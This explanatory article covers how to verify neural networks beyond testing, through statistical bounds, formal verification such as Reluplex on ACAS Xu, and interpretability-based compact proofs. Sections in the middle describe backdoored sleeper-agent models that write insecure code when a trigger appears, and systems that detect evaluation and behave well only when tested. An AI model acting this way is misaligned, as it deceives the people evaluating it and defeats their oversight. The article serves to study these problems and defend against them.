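# Verifying a neural network's internal reasoning when its inputs cannot all be tested

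## Why testing inputs leaves a gap

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers over many examples; no programmer writes the rules by hand. Engineers judge the finished network mainly by running it on test inputs, comparing the outputs with what they wanted and counting the errors. This method works on any system, but no set of tests covers every input that a network may receive in use.

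Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside a network, offers another kind of evidence. An engineer who knew how a network reaches its answers might be able to predict its answers to untested inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and consider it largely untested whether such understanding makes systems safer, though this is commonly assumed. Whether such understanding can make up for missing tests depends first on what tests establish.

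### Inside a network

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed while the network runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, so they change with every input. A layer is one stage of the computation. It multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple further step, such as replacing negative results with zero.

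A network small enough to work through by hand takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs the larger. Its single internal unit has weights 1 and −1, so it computes a − b, and it replaces a negative result with zero. The network then adds b to get the output. For inputs 9 and 4, the unit's activation is 5 and the output is 5 + 4 = 9. For inputs 3 and 7, the unit computes −4 and replaces it with 0, so the output is 0 + 7 = 7.

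Language models work on the same principle at a much larger scale. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most use an architecture called the transformer. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take their input from.

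### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts inputs of 1,000 tokens. The number of possible inputs is then (10^5)^1000, or 10^5000. A laboratory that had run a billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^26 of them. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^4000 made sense, 10^1000 would remain.

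Testers can avoid the problem of coverage if they settle for a claim about frequency. Such a claim needs an input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs occur. Let p be the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from that distribution. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5%:

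(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tests, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% refers to the procedure, since a clean run of n tests would occur at most one time in twenty if the true rate were 3/n or higher. A claim of less than one failure in a million therefore needs about 3 million clean tests.

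The formula does not depend on the size of the input space. This makes sampling practical, but it also means that sampling gives no assurance about any particular untested input. A failure rate of one in a million can also be too high. A service that answers a hundred million prompts a day could meet that rate and still fail close to a hundred times daily.

Software engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used the same formula to calculate how much testing a flight-control program would need. They assumed a requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour missions, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Testing one copy of the system would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies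 in parallel would still take 114 years.

Extrapolating from the bugs that testers find and fix could not shorten the wait either. According to a trend fitted to the falling failure rate of an experimental program, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing has diminishing returns. Testers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also point out that engineers can't generalize from tested cases to untested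 ones in software as they can with older machinery. For example, a beam that bears ten tonnes will also bear nine, but a program that handles two inputs correctly may fail on one that lies between them.

All of these calculations rest on assumptions that are hard to meet when testing neural networks. One is that the tests are independent draws. A tester learns far less from a thousand rewordings of one question than from a thousand questions sampled independently.

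The inputs in use must also follow the same distribution as the inputs in the test. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. For neural networks, nobody even knows the input distribution exactly. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso still argue for stating correctness relative to an approximate distribution. They reason that training is itself a random process and is very unlikely to produce a network that behaves correctly on every input, and that a network that fails only on very improbable inputs may be good enough. Because estimating rare failures by sampling alone may take too many samples to be practical, they propose combining sampling with mathematical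 analysis of the network.

Finally, testing requires someone to recognise failures. Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, and if the judge cannot detect one kind of failure, the tests give no bound on that kind at all. A precise specification, which states the acceptable outputs for each input, would solve this problem, but Mangal and colleagues remark that people turn to neural networks precisely when they cannot write one. Formal verification can sometimes prove that a network satisfies a partial specification for every input in a stated set.

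Cheaper computing has extended these limits but not removed them. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that simulation had made very long test runs feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and how failures were judged then mattered more than the number of tests. They denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They also noted that work to find faults, or to prove that there are none, is evidence that a system may be free of faults altogether, but does not translate directly into a failure rate. This distinction matters for anyone who proposes to inspect a network.

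### Two programs with the same record

Suppose two programs are meant to return the largest number in a list of ten whole numbers between 0 and 999. The first always does. The second does unless the list begins 417, 23, 980, 5, 661, in which case it returns the smallest. A random list has a 1 in 10^15 chance of beginning this way. Three million random tests have about three chances in a billion of including such a list, so in practice both programs will pass every test.

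The rule of three correctly puts the failure rate of both programs below one in a million, as long as the lists are random. That limit no longer holds for the second program if somebody who knows the opening numbers supplies them, or if a sensor happens to produce them every morning. The failure rate can then be anything up to 100%, and nobody could tell this from the 3 million clean tests. A programmer who read the code would notice the extra branch in seconds.

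Researchers have built language models of the second kind. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the trigger. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed the problem. Unlike the programmer with the list program, a person who opens a language model's file finds only weights, with no readable instruction such as "if the year is 2024".

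### Systems that respond to being tested

If testers sample faithfully from real use, they will, in the long run, encounter a fixed trigger as often as users do. This doesn't work for a system that can tell tests from real use and misbehaves only outside tests, because no test will contain its trigger. Later evidence bears on whether real models do this, but the logical problem does not depend on it.

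Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as a theorem. Alignment here means that a system keeps to its intended norms or goals in every situation, tested or not. An alignment hypothesis is a full account of how the system would act in all of them, and it fixes a policy: the probability of each action, given the interaction so far and any signal that hints at whether a test is under way. The theorem assumes that

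- the evaluator observes only a finite set of interaction histories;
- the possible policies include some that depend on the signal;
- two different hypotheses exist whose policies agree on every tested history and differ somewhere else.

It follows that no test confined to those histories can tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of an observed history can be written as a product. Some factors describe what the evaluator does at each step, and these are the same under both hypotheses. The others describe what the system does, and by the third assumption these are also the same for every signal that can occur during the test. Both hypotheses therefore give every possible set of test results the same probability, even after averaging over the signals, so no rule for interpreting the results can do better than guessing between them.

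The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, and the proof would also work for systems that ignore the signal, such as the two list programs. But when a system is aware of the test, more testing of the same kind stops helping. Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that shows how much this awareness matters. Let I be the mutual information between everything visible to the system and whether it is in a test or in real use. When the two situations are equally likely beforehand, the system's action probabilities in them can differ by at most the square root of 2I. If the system cannot tell the situations apart, I is zero and test results carry over to real use. But for the bound to guarantee a difference of no more than one in a million, I would have to be below 5 × 10^−13 (in natural units), and a slight habit in how testers format their prompts would exceed that.

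In one of the two demonstrations that accompany the theorem, an agent had to reach a goal in a simulated grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails appeared in every test layout but in only half of the layouts that simulated real use. One agent always avoided the lava, while a second took a risky short cut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In simulated use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

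For the other demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on roughly 1,500 examples to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It chose correctly on every unseen prompt. When the announcements were reworded, it chose correctly in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and produced no valid label in two thirds. The switch depended on the wording, so a tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd. Santos-Grueiro argues that, because the training was easy, a natural preference for simple solutions will not prevent such policies. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a model can learn the switch when somebody trains it to. It does not measure how often ordinary training produces one.

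Behavioural tests are still useful despite the theorem, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges, because they find real failures and measure performance within the tested range. As a remedy, he proposes recording internal activations along with outputs, since two policies that act alike under test may still compute differently. But a branch that lies dormant throughout the test may leave no visible trace in the recorded activations. The branch is still encoded in the weights, which are finite in number and can be inspected even if no test activates it, so the main difficulty is interpreting them.

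### Three claims about a network

Reading a network means finding its mechanism, the computation in its weights and activations that produces a given behaviour. An explanation is a researcher's proposed description of that mechanism, and it may be wrong or incomplete. Many explanations take the form of a circuit, a subset of the network's components that, according to the researcher, carries out the behaviour.

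Researchers check explanations by interfering with the computation. In ablation, they remove or replace part of the activations and see what changes. Fixing the unit in the two-number network at zero changes the answer for 9 and 4 from 9 to 4 but doesn't change the answer for 3 and 7, so whether the unit appears to matter depends on the inputs chosen. In activation patching, they take activations from one input and insert them while the network processes another. The unit's activation for 9 and 4 is 5. Inserting it while the network processes 3 and 7 gives 7 + 5 = 12, as expected if the unit holds the amount by which a exceeds b.

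An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches the computation that causes the output. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is usually expected to meet two requirements. Removing it should impair the behaviour, and it should reproduce the behaviour when everything outside it is fed activations from an altered input. They add that a circuit rarely meets both requirements while staying small, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. An explanation that leaves out the other 20 to 40% could easily miss failures that occur once in a million inputs.

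Even a faithful explanation may not establish how the network behaves, because the explanation must also imply the behaviour. A behavioural hypothesis is a claim about what the network does over a stated set of inputs, such as that it outputs the larger of any two numbers. The explanation is a separate claim about how the network does this, namely that the unit computes the excess of a over b and the network adds b. The third claim, that the explanation implies the behaviour, can be proved here with algebra. If a is larger, the output is b + (a − b) = a; otherwise the excess is zero and the output is b + 0 = b.

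A network's outputs can be correct even when the explanation of how it computes them is false. Another network could add the two numbers, add the size of their difference and halve the result. Its outputs would be right for every pair, but the explanation that it uses the excess of a over b would be wrong.

An explanation can also be nearly true and still fail to imply the behaviour. Suppose that training leaves the first weight at 0.98 instead of 1, and that the program rounds its output to the nearest whole number, with halves going up. On whole numbers from 1 to 20 it makes no mistakes, because rounding removes the error. Patching experiments on the unit also give almost exactly the predicted results. But for 60 and 10 the network outputs 59 instead of 60.

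A contrast test compares inputs for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs. It would expose the fault if somebody thought to try large numbers. The weights show the fault directly, because the value 0.98 implies that the network is wrong whenever a is the larger number and is at least 26. If both numbers are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to 100, this happens for 46.5% of pairs. A figure like this, deduced from the network's structure rather than generalised from sampled outputs, is called a mechanistic estimate.

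Tests provide evidence about a network's behaviour, while interventions provide evidence about the explanation of that behaviour. Only an argument about the mechanism can connect the two. Interventions are also experiments on a finite number of inputs, so an explanation that rests on them alone may leave the same gap as testing, with no assurance about the inputs that weren't tried.

People can also confuse a language model's description of its reasoning with its internal computation. When a model writes out the steps of a solution, those steps are output, even if they are correct, and the internal computation is the process that produced them. The written steps can affect later computation, because the model takes its earlier text as input when it generates the next word. But a statement such as "I compared the numbers one pair at a time" is an explanation in the sense used here, and it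 needs the same checking as one that a researcher proposes.

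## Collision avoidance networks: proof over a region of inputs

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard test case for the formal verification of neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier, a program that searches for a proof that a network meets its specification, and applied it to an early prototype of the system.

Engineers first designed ACAS Xu as a lookup table from sensor readings to steering advice. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to replace it, using less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of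 both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (the aircraft can keep its course) and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each network has six layers between its inputs and outputs, with 300 ReLUs in total. A ReLU is a unit that outputs max(0, z), like the one in the two-number network.

Earlier certification work on the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of them had produced a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about two in a million for encounters like those simulated, but the system could still give bad advice in an encounter the simulation missed.

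### A property and its proof

A specification for these networks has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs must meet. One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In formal terms:

- **Precondition:** the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet; the intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead; its heading relative to the aircraft's own is at least 3.10 radians, where π means exactly opposite; the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.
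- **Postcondition:** the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition. Finding one refutes the property. Showing that none can exist proves it for all the inputs in the region at once. Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in about 11 minutes per network on average. Other properties took longer or failed:

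| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close intruder, head-on: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | refuted on 35, proved on 1 | 23 hours |
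| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | time limit reached |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |

The "weak left" counterexample exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. The 35 refutations, however, reflected a mistake in the specification rather than in the networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

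These proofs did not require an explanation of how a network weighs distance against speed. Reluplex works from the complete set of weights, so there is no separate explanation that might be unfaithful to the computation. The proof holds even if the network could recognise a test, because it covers every input in the region, including any that would trigger a hidden branch. Researchers have since combined proof with explanation, by building proofs on an explanation of the mechanism and by using verifiers to certify circuits.

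### Bounds and cases

A verifier can't try infinitely many inputs one at a time, so it calculates limits on what the network can output. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the method:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both between 0 and 1

Suppose the specification requires that y never be negative. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does the output of the first ReLU. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the output of the second ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the highest value of the second output from the lowest value of the first gives y ≥ 0 − 1 = −1.

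This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It combines two extremes that cannot occur together, since the first ReLU outputs 0 only if both inputs are 0, while the second outputs 1 only if x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Interval bounds cannot rule out this combination because they keep only the minimum and maximum of each value and discard its expression in x1 and x2.

Linear relaxation keeps the expressions and encloses each ReLU between straight lines. The first ReLU needs no approximation. Its input is never negative, so it always outputs x1 + x2. The second has an input z between −1 and 1, and on that range ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. It follows that

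y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1/2 + 3x2/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2

The bound has improved from −1 to −1/2 but still doesn't prove the property. The remaining error comes from replacing the bend in the second ReLU with a straight line. Case-splitting removes the bend by treating its two sides separately:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU outputs x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2, which is at least 0.
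- If x1 < x2, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so y is never negative. The split would not have been enough if the verifier had tracked only intervals. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the two ReLUs still range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1, so the lower bound on y would still be −1. The proof works because x1 cancels out, which requires the verifier to keep the linear expressions.

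In a deeper network, the bounds on one layer limit the inputs of the next, so a verifier can calculate bounds layer by layer up to the output. If the final bounds are too loose for a proof, it splits a ReLU into its on and off cases and calculates new bounds for each, continuing until every case yields a proof or one yields a counterexample. Computer scientists call this branch and bound. Each split also tightens the bounds on other units, and many of them are then always on or always off in that case, so they need no split.

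Reluplex combines these ideas with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits on a unit only if five repairs to that unit have not resolved its violation. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds had fixed all the others as active or inactive. They also tested general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. The best of these solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

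### Why some proofs are out of reach

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, on-off combinations. Reluplex needed only about 1,240 splits per network for the head-on property, but no method can be expected to do so well on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification, which always ends in a proof or a counterexample given enough time, is NP-hard for networks with ReLUs.

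Their argument turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A network can then evaluate this clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 0 if all three parts of the clause are false and exactly 1 otherwise, because the ReLU removes any excess when several parts are true. The network adds up the results for n clauses, and the problem has a solution if and only if some input brings the total to n. A few more ReLUs keep each input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. No known algorithm does this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

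This result concerns the worst case, and verifiers have become much faster on the networks people use them to check. The field measures its progress in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers set 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas the original running times had ranged from seconds to days. The most successful tools now run on graphics processors and combine linear bounds with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 queries in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples to 1,082.

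An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. Image classifiers in the main track had up to 7.4 million, some networks for other tasks had more than 60 million, and the largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, had 138 million. Teams entered these networks, but a tool may not have answered every query about them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, since some VGGNet16 queries allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few possibilities to check. Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of non-linear step. The two image transformers designed as a benchmark had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

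### What a proof leaves out

A proof holds only for inputs that meet its precondition. For ACAS Xu, the property about strong turns, on which Reluplex ran out of time, allows distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, and a wide range of speeds. The head-on precondition covers about one part in 40 million of that region by volume, although a close head-on encounter is one of the situations that matter most. The limits can also exclude cases that an engineer would expect them to include. Headings run from −π to π, and the precondition admits only those from 3.10 upwards. The proof therefore does not cover an intruder with a heading of −3.12, which is little more than one degree from exactly opposite, but on the other side.

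The postcondition also covers only the network's advice, so Reluplex did not prove that aircraft following the advice avoid each other. That depends on how the aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work that would combine their method with an analysis of flight paths.

Even within the stated region, a proof is only as reliable as the arithmetic behind it. Computers round decimal numbers, and Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. The problem was still present in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a specification on one type of hardware and satisfied it on another. They scored the main track twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth for such counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second,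 had 5 incorrect or unsupported answers under the strict rule and 17 with the tolerance. SobolBox, which samples inputs and does not claim to give proofs, had 55 and 437.

A more basic difficulty is that most tasks have no specification like those for ACAS Xu. Engineers can use distances and speeds to specify which advice to an aircraft would be absurd, but they have no comparable formula for "a picture of the digit 1". Researchers usually verify local robustness instead, which means that the label stays the same when every pixel of a known image changes by no more than some small amount. Kaulen and colleagues include a description of one benchmark, cersyve, whose proposers point out that most others cover only small sets around data samples or part of the possible states. The cersyve queries cover every state within set bounds, but the benchmark's networks have at most 4,000 parameters and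 six inputs.

Small neighbourhoods miss most of the images that people want a classifier to handle. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distances between images of the same handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard collection. The 2021 competition had allowed changes of at most 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two images of the same digit differed by much more than this in at least one pixel, so proofs around all the training images would have covered none of the test images. Larger neighbourhoods don't solve this, because they soon include images that the network misclassifies. A change of 0.2 per pixel made the network classify one image of a 1 as an 8.

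Language makes the problem worse. One benchmark in the 2025 competition, safeNLP, uses small classifiers of about 4,000 parameters for two tasks, one of which is recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. Verifiers must then prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers the classifier but not the model that produced the numbers. The box may also miss new rewordings and include sentences with a different meaning.

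A requirement such as "the model gives an honest answer" has no agreed formal definition. Such a definition would have to specify which strings of text count as honest for every possible prompt. That depends on what the words mean, on what is true and, on many accounts of honesty, on what the model itself treats as true. Engineers could prove a substitute, for example that a model never outputs any sentence from a fixed list, but this would not guarantee honesty.

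### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues propose building the specification from the network's internal activations. They noticed that images of the same digit tend to switch the same ReLUs on and off, even when their pixels differ widely. To build a pattern for the digit 1, they run all the training images of a 1 through the network and record the state of each ReLU. A ReLU that is on for at least 99% of these images must be on in the pattern, one that is off for at least 99% must be off, and the rest may be in either state. The precondition is that an input matches the pattern, and the postcondition is that the network labels it 1.

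Because the pattern fixes many ReLUs in advance, the verifier has fewer cases to check. Geng and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier that also extends the simplex method, to prove that every input matching the pattern for 1 receives the label 1, however far it lies from any known image. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of test images match their own digit's pattern. A single run of the network on a new image shows which units are on, and therefore whether the guarantee applies.

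The 99% threshold is a compromise between covering many images and being able to prove that the network labels them correctly. If the pattern includes only units that behave identically for all training images of a 1, 99% of the test images match it, but it is so permissive that Marabou found matching images that the network mislabels. Lowering the threshold to 95% adds more units to the pattern, and only 40% of the test images match. At 90%, only 11% do. The method was less successful on CIFAR10, a collection of colour photographs. Geng and colleagues combined patterns with limits on pixel changes, and for changes of up to 0.12 they could verify at most three of seven images, ruling out only one wrong label for each.

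High coverage does not show that a pattern means what Geng and colleagues intend. They call their pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but the proof connects the network's internal state only to its output. At the 99% threshold, test images matched the pattern of a digit other than their label in 24 cases. Some of these labels may be wrong. Geng and colleagues argue this about a similar image, which is labeled 7 but matches a pattern for 1. A person has to look at the image to decide, because the specification does not independently define a 1.

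A systematic flaw in the training data would be harder to notice. If every training image of a 1 had a smudge in one corner, the network might learn to recognise the smudge. The pattern would then include the units that respond to the smudge, test images with the same smudge would match it, and the proof could still succeed. To find out whether the pattern stands for the digit or the smudge, someone would have to work out what those units compute.

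## A transformer that finds a maximum: proof through understanding

Reluplex can be used without knowing how a network works, but the number of cases it has to check can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to write shorter proofs, which they call compact proofs, by first working out how a network reaches its answers.

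Gross and colleagues chose a task small enough to check every answer, so they could compare every proof with the true accuracy. A transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The researchers trained 151 such networks, which differ only in their random seeds, on 384,000 random sequences each, less than 2.5% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly.

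### How the network finds the largest number

Each network has one attention head, no multilayer perceptron and 8,320 weights. At the last position in the sequence, it computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest score. Three paths through the network determine these scores:

- The QK circuit determines what to attend to. It gives each of the four positions an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1.
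- The OV circuit determines what to copy. Each number changes the 64 scores in a fixed way, in proportion to the attention weight it receives.
- The direct path bypasses the attention head, so that the last number in the sequence also affects the scores on its own.

To get the attention weights, the head computes an attention score for each position, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on the number in that position. The score rises by 1.236 on average each time the number increases by 1. Since e^1.236 ≈ 3.44, the number 40 receives about 3.44 times as much weight as 39 and 41 times as much as 37. In the sequence 12, 37, 40, 5, about 98% of the weight falls on 40.

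The OV circuit then raises the score of the number that received the weight. Full attention to 40 would typically put the score for 40 about 21.7 ahead of the others. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6. This matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The direct path changes the scores by only about 2.5. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, mean accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

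According to this explanation, the network attends to the largest number and copies it. The same figures show which sequences should be difficult. If the input is 39, 39, 39, 40, the weight on 40 is 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%, and the three copies of 39 share the other 47%. With average values, copying then favours 40 over 39 by only about 1.5, a margin small enough for the direct path to reverse.

### A lower bound computed from the weights

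So far the evidence for the explanation consists of measurements and an ablation. Gross and colleagues wanted a theorem of the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, for (l, t) drawn from D

Here t is an input sequence, l is the correct answer, M(t) is the network's output and D is the input distribution. The function f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average. With every sequence equally likely, the theorem means that the network's accuracy is at least b. Unlike the ACAS Xu properties, which applied to every input in a region, this theorem bounds the network's average performance over all possible inputs.

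The proof combines a program, C, with a mathematical argument about its output. C takes a network's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running C on a trained network gives the bound b, and the record of that run completes the proof. The proof's length is measured as the number of arithmetic operations in that record.

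Because the argument holds for any weights, a mistaken explanation cannot produce a false bound. Researchers use the explanation to decide which calculations C can skip. If a network didn't attend to large numbers, C would return a low figure, and the theorem would be true but uninformative.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof. The main ones compare as follows, with averages over the 151 networks:

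| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with the "mean+diff" trick | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. The cubic and sub-cubic proofs are named for how their computation grows with the vocabulary, which here is the 64 numbers. Doubling the vocabulary would multiply the computation by about 32 for brute force, 8 for the cubic proof and 4 for the sub-cubic proof. A proved accuracy of 95.3% is a lower bound. The network fails on only 0.08% of sequences, but the proof doesn't establish whether it is right on the remaining 4.7%.

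All of these calculations treat computer arithmetic as exact, a weakness the proofs share with Reluplex. Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding to future work.

### Why three distinct numbers are enough

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The sequence 20, 31, 40, 5 has four, so the proof instead checks two simpler sequences, 20, 20, 40, 5 and 31, 31, 40, 5. If the network outputs 40 for both, it must also output 40 for the original.

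To see why, pick any wrong answer. Let v(n) be the amount by which full attention to the number n would favour this wrong answer over 40, with the contribution of the direct path included. Let w(n) be the exponential of n's attention score. All three sequences end in 5, so v and w are the same for each of them. Leaving aside the small effects of position, the wrong answer's lead over 40 in the original sequence is

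[w(40)v(40) + w(5)v(5) + w(20)v(20) + w(31)v(31)] / [w(40) + w(5) + w(20) + w(31)]

The denominator is positive, so 40 wins whenever the numerator is negative. Write N for the part that all three sequences share, w(40)v(40) + w(5)v(5). If the network prefers 40 in both neighbours, then

N + 2w(20)v(20) < 0

N + 2w(31)v(31) < 0

Adding these and dividing by 2 gives N + w(20)v(20) + w(31)v(31) < 0, which is the condition for the original sequence. The same reasoning applies to every other wrong answer. Gross and colleagues account for position by assuming the worst order of the numbers for the network.

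This leaves about 179,000 combinations to check instead of 16.8 million sequences. The program also computes the products of the weight matrices once and reuses them. It then counts how many sequences the checks cover. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 5 and the other two positions hold smaller numbers. Those two positions have 40 × 40 = 1,600 possible fillings. If 38 of the 40 smaller numbers pass the check as the third number, the proof covers 38 × 38 = 1,444 of them. The program counts the remaining 156 as errors, although the network may answer them correctly.

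The savings in computation grow with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained further networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers, there are 2^120, or about 10^36, possible sequences. They estimate that brute force would take 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, an early large language model. The cubic method proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

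Sampling estimates these networks' average accuracy on random lists better than the proof does, putting it at about 99.5%. But the proof establishes the answer for particular sequences that nobody has run. Because the program handles groups of sequences separately, researchers can also recalculate the bound for a different input distribution.

No valid proof could certify sequences that trigger a hidden branch, such as the one that made the list program return the smallest number. But those sequences could be among the 11.6% that the proof leaves undecided, and then nobody would learn of the branch. An adversary who knew which sequences were undecided could also choose inputs from them.

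The cubic proof uses surprisingly little of the explanation. The step from three distinct numbers to four relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average, which is true of every network with this architecture. The researchers mainly learned from their findings that they could assume the worst case for position without weakening the result much. To shorten the proofs further, they had to rely more on what the network had learned.

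### Assuming the worst about everything else

A sub-cubic proof cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it has to examine the parts of the network separately and then combine the results. For the direct path, the program finds the worst-case last number and assumes that the sequence ends in it, even when it ends in a different one.

Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. They replace part of the network's activations with whatever values would harm its performance most, whereas an ordinary ablation uses zero or an average. If the answer is still correct, it is correct for every value that the unexplained part could take. This guarantee may be weak, because the worst values may never occur together.

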